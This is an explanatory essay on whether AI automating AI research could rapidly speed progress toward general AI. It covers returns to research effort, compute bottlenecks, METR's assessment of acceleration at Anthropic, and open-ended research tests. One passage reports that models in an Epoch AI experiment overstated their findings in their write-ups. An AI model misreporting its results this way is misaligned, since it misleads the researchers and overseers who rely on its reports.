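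The search for training methods is the closest of the three to a single decisive improvement, since a better method could help with every subject at once. Yang argues that AI can search through more possible methods than human researchers could by hand. That is an advantage only if the AI can tell which methods are good. Eurisko could try thousands of fleets because each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. An advance like the transformer might not stand out in such a quick test.

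## Whether AI research done by AI would make the change fast

An AI that became very good at finding better training methods might be able to build a general AI without being good at anything else. Suppose it can do everything that the researchers at an AI company do, but can't draft a will, diagnose a rash or fold a shirt. It could design a new model, train it on law, medicine and housework, find out where it fails, and try again until the new model could learn all three. The least plausible part of the 2014 commenter's idea was that a single-minded machine would itself become general, and that would no longer be necessary.

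AI companies are trying to build AI that can do AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. The company expects that, with enough computing power, this trend will lead to an AI that designs and develops its successor without people. It also says that it is "not there yet" and that this outcome isn't inevitable.

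The argument requires research skill to be narrow enough to arrive before general intelligence and powerful enough to produce it. The more abilities research takes, the more an AI that has them all could probably achieve, but the less narrow that AI would be.

Research at an AI company seems to take many abilities. Epoch AI divided it into more than sixty tasks in six categories, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Besides writing code, somebody has to choose a question worth asking, suspect that a surprisingly good result is a bug, and decide when to give up. A narrow program can adjust a model's settings and keep whatever scores best, but it would never have come up with the transformer. The AIs that now do much of the work are language models, which were trained on text about subjects such as law and medicine before they ran any experiments. So in practice this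 route to general AI starts from an AI that is already broad but uneven, not from a narrow one like a chess program.

Research skill might also not be enough to make AI general. A model can't learn to fold shirts without some experience of cloth, real or simulated. Its work also has to be tested, and an AI researcher that knew no law couldn't tell good legal advice from bad. It would have to ask lawyers or use answers that lawyers had already marked, just as the hyperagents relied on proofs that experts had graded. A better learner would probably still need some examples and marked answers, though fewer.

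### Whether each improvement makes the next one quicker

While people do AI research, companies increase the effort behind it by hiring more researchers. Once AI does the research, each improvement in AI also adds to the effort behind the next one. But researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later improvements are harder to make. Bostrom's formula calculates the rate of progress as effort divided by difficulty, so progress speeds up only if effort grows faster than difficulty.

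Forecasters often combine the two in a single number, r, which is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software of twice the quality lets the same chips do twice as much work, including research.

Suppose r is 2. Doubling the total effort then doubles software quality twice, so a single doubling of quality needs the total effort to grow by a factor of only about 1.41, the square root of 2. Each doubling takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before. The AI doing the work is now twice as productive, so the time needed changes by a factor of 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next takes about 8.5. For any value of r:

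time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work as the last. An AI that is twice as productive then needs twice as long for the next doubling, or 24 months instead of 12.

| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | about 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
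| 1.2 | 10.7 months | about 6 years |
| 2 | 8.5 months | about 3 years |

Ten doublings would make the software about a thousand times better. Small differences in r matter a great deal here, because they compound.

With r at 2, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 41 months, which is impossible in any real system. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, calls this hyperbolic growth and points out that in finite systems some friction usually slows it long before it reaches infinity, so the curve ends up S-shaped. Nobody knows where the friction would start for AI research. If it started after three doublings, software would be eight times better, which is useful but perhaps no broader, while friction that started after thirty would hardly matter to anyone living through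 the change.

#### Why the history doesn't settle r

An estimate of r from past data depends on what counts as research effort. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about threefold a year over the long run, or roughly 1.6 doublings. Suppose that over the same period the number of researchers doubled each year and the computing used for experiments quadrupled each year. Then r is 1.6 if effort includes only researchers, 0.8 if it includes only computing, and 1.06 if the two are given equal weight.

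The same history therefore fits a runaway acceleration, a gradual slowdown or something very close to the border between them. The rate of progress is also uncertain. Genewein and colleagues cite another estimate, sixfold a year, which would raise the three values to about 2.6, 1.3 and 1.7.

### Enough researchers and not enough chips

Whether research effort is measured by people or by computing power matters because AI can supply extra researchers much more easily than extra chips. A company could run a million copies of an excellent AI researcher and still have only one data centre to test their ideas in.

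Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments are about equally important:

research effort = √(labour × computing for experiments)

If the number of chips stays fixed, an AI that is twice as productive raises effort only by a factor of 1.41. With r at 2, each doubling of software quality also takes 1.41 times as much work as the one before, so every doubling takes 12 months. Progress would slow down at any lower value of r, so fixing the number of chips raises the value needed for acceleration from 1 to 2.

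One argument for fast progress is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing needed to train a test model, the same chips can train twice as many, and the value of r needed for acceleration falls back towards 1. This works only if researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size. The transformer suggests that they sometimes can't, because its advantage grew with the amount of computing. If the best ideas show their advantage only in models close to the largest anyone can train, experiments will have to grow as fast as software improves, which cancels the saving.

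Other parts of research could also slow progress. A reader commenting on a post by Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered researchers who spend half their time writing code. If nothing can replace the other half of their work, even instantaneous coding can at most double their output. The estimates in the post were Kwa's own, and some colleagues at METR disagreed with them.

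Genewein and colleagues describe several further limits. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and some people doubt this can last. Each year, hardware has also become about 1.5 times as cost-effective and algorithms have improved threefold, so the total gain is about 11-fold a year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3), or 4.5-fold without the growth in spending. More advanced models may need much more computing to run, leaving less for research. High-quality training data may run out, though models may be able to replace it by practising in simulations or in the world. None of these limits would obviously stop progress, but they are reasons to expect that r, or the effort behind it, won't stay constant for ten doublings.

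### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from inside one company, Anthropic. A METR team with the combined working hours of two or three full-time employees spent eleven weeks there, up to late October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

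Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to tests than its competitors' are.

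METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, though other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025.

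Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of them is that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This finding matters most for whether progress will keep speeding up, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

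#### How much faster the researchers must be

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling research labour. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why in three steps.

Progress comes from growth in training computing as well as from better algorithms. With the figures from Genewein and colleagues, the two together bring an 11-fold gain in an ordinary year, and twice the pace would bring a gain of about 127-fold. If computing grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply about 34-fold of that instead of threefold, so they have to improve 3.2 times as fast. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

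Labour is only one source of better algorithms. If it counts equally with computing for experiments, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra estimates that labour has to increase about tenfold in all. Anthropic staff had informally estimated the benefit they got from internal models at about twelvefold.

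She compares this to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside, which is far more useful than having ten assistants. The agreement between ten and twelve is encouraging for her model but isn't a strong test of it. People are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up, and a different balance between labour and computing would change the answer a lot.

If these figures are roughly accurate, both sides of the computing dispute are partly right. A tenfold increase in labour doubled progress, so more labour does speed up research, but something else is already limiting it.

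#### Whether the acceleration will continue

Cotra argues that better models should speed researchers up even more, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz quotes another extrapolation, by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and may almost fully automate it by the end of that year.

One doubling of the pace doesn't show whether r is above or below the value needed for acceleration. If ten times as much labour suddenly became available, progress would jump whether r was high or low. It would then keep speeding up if r was high, or slow again as ideas got harder to find if r was low, but the first few months might look much the same. Forecasters have also been wrong about the recent past. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in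 2026.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes this as two years of normal progress in a single year. The company may "observe or expect" the acceleration, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it. On November 10, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen in current models.

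The day before, the company had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, which it did not think met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about a trend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, just short of the required 2, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold.

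Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's data, with its unreleased models included, fit a steadily accelerating trend rather than a single jump. Someone who looked only at the company's public models could argue that there was one large step, with the arrival of Claude Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. On his reading, that apparent step was a series of smaller advances that the public had not seen.

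### When nobody has specified the task

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, but much of AI research isn't well specified. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models can invent something new. The researchers chose a recently published training method, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked models that had never seen it to find a method that worked as well.

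In experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups also overstated their findings. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, although they already had information about it.

Overstated results would be a serious problem for a company that let AI run the whole research process. If one AI reports a success that isn't real and another builds on it, they could spend the time they saved pursuing mistakes. People at the company would have to check the work, and their reading speed would limit how much faster the research could go.

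*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies that Kirgis and colleagues carried out in July 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and allowed them six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

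This evidence comes from only one training method and two research questions. The original authors may also have preferred their own approach to an unfamiliar one, though they knew the problems better than any other judge. The results may not hold for long. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure in public models.

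The failures are compatible with the acceleration at Anthropic, where people still work with the models. An AI can save researchers a lot of time by writing code and running experiments, even if people still have to supply the ideas. The steps left to people would then limit the pace, as in the accounts example.

An AI that learned to choose good research directions might remove that limit suddenly. The speed of research would then jump, but the AI would still have to do the research.

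### A hundred steps in a year

If making an AI general requires 120 separate improvements and people find one a month, the work takes ten years. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the same 120 improvements take one year. A customer who tried the models only at the start and end of that year would see a single enormous change, even though the engineers had made 120 improvements.

The engineers would have less time to react to each item on that list. If a thorough safety test takes two months, developers make two improvements at the old pace while they wait for the result, but twenty at the new pace, by which time the tested model is well out of date. The intermediate models that make a gradual rise safer would still exist, but people might not have time to study them.

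Faster research doesn't determine how many improvements generality requires. If Byrnes is right that intelligence has a simple core, AI doing research might find it sooner, and that one discovery could provide most of the generality. He doesn't think this jump would need any feedback from AI doing research. If generality is an ensemble of many abilities, AI doing research would build them faster. Genewein and colleagues lean towards many steps, since they attribute past efficiency gains mostly to small changes that add up rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. That is hard to reconcile with the estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that the transformer supplied 72% of the savings they could explain. But Genewein and colleagues also expect that a series of large changes may describe the future better than one big step when AI reaches the human level.

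More research also doesn't necessarily broaden what AI can do. A company that can suddenly do ten times as much research may spend the extra effort on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and better models help with the next round of research. Its score on an index of well-specified tasks could then rise twice as fast without its models getting better at folding shirts. METR's result is therefore strong evidence of faster progress, but much weaker evidence that AI is becoming general faster.

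Outsiders who want warning of such a change would need to know how much of the research AI is doing. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains and possible discontinuities. They suggest that people who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. They also expect companies to be reluctant to share the figures because doing so could help competitors or attract regulation.

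Even the companies developing AI may be late to notice that progress has sped up, because the change appears in test scores only after the research behind it is finished. Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.
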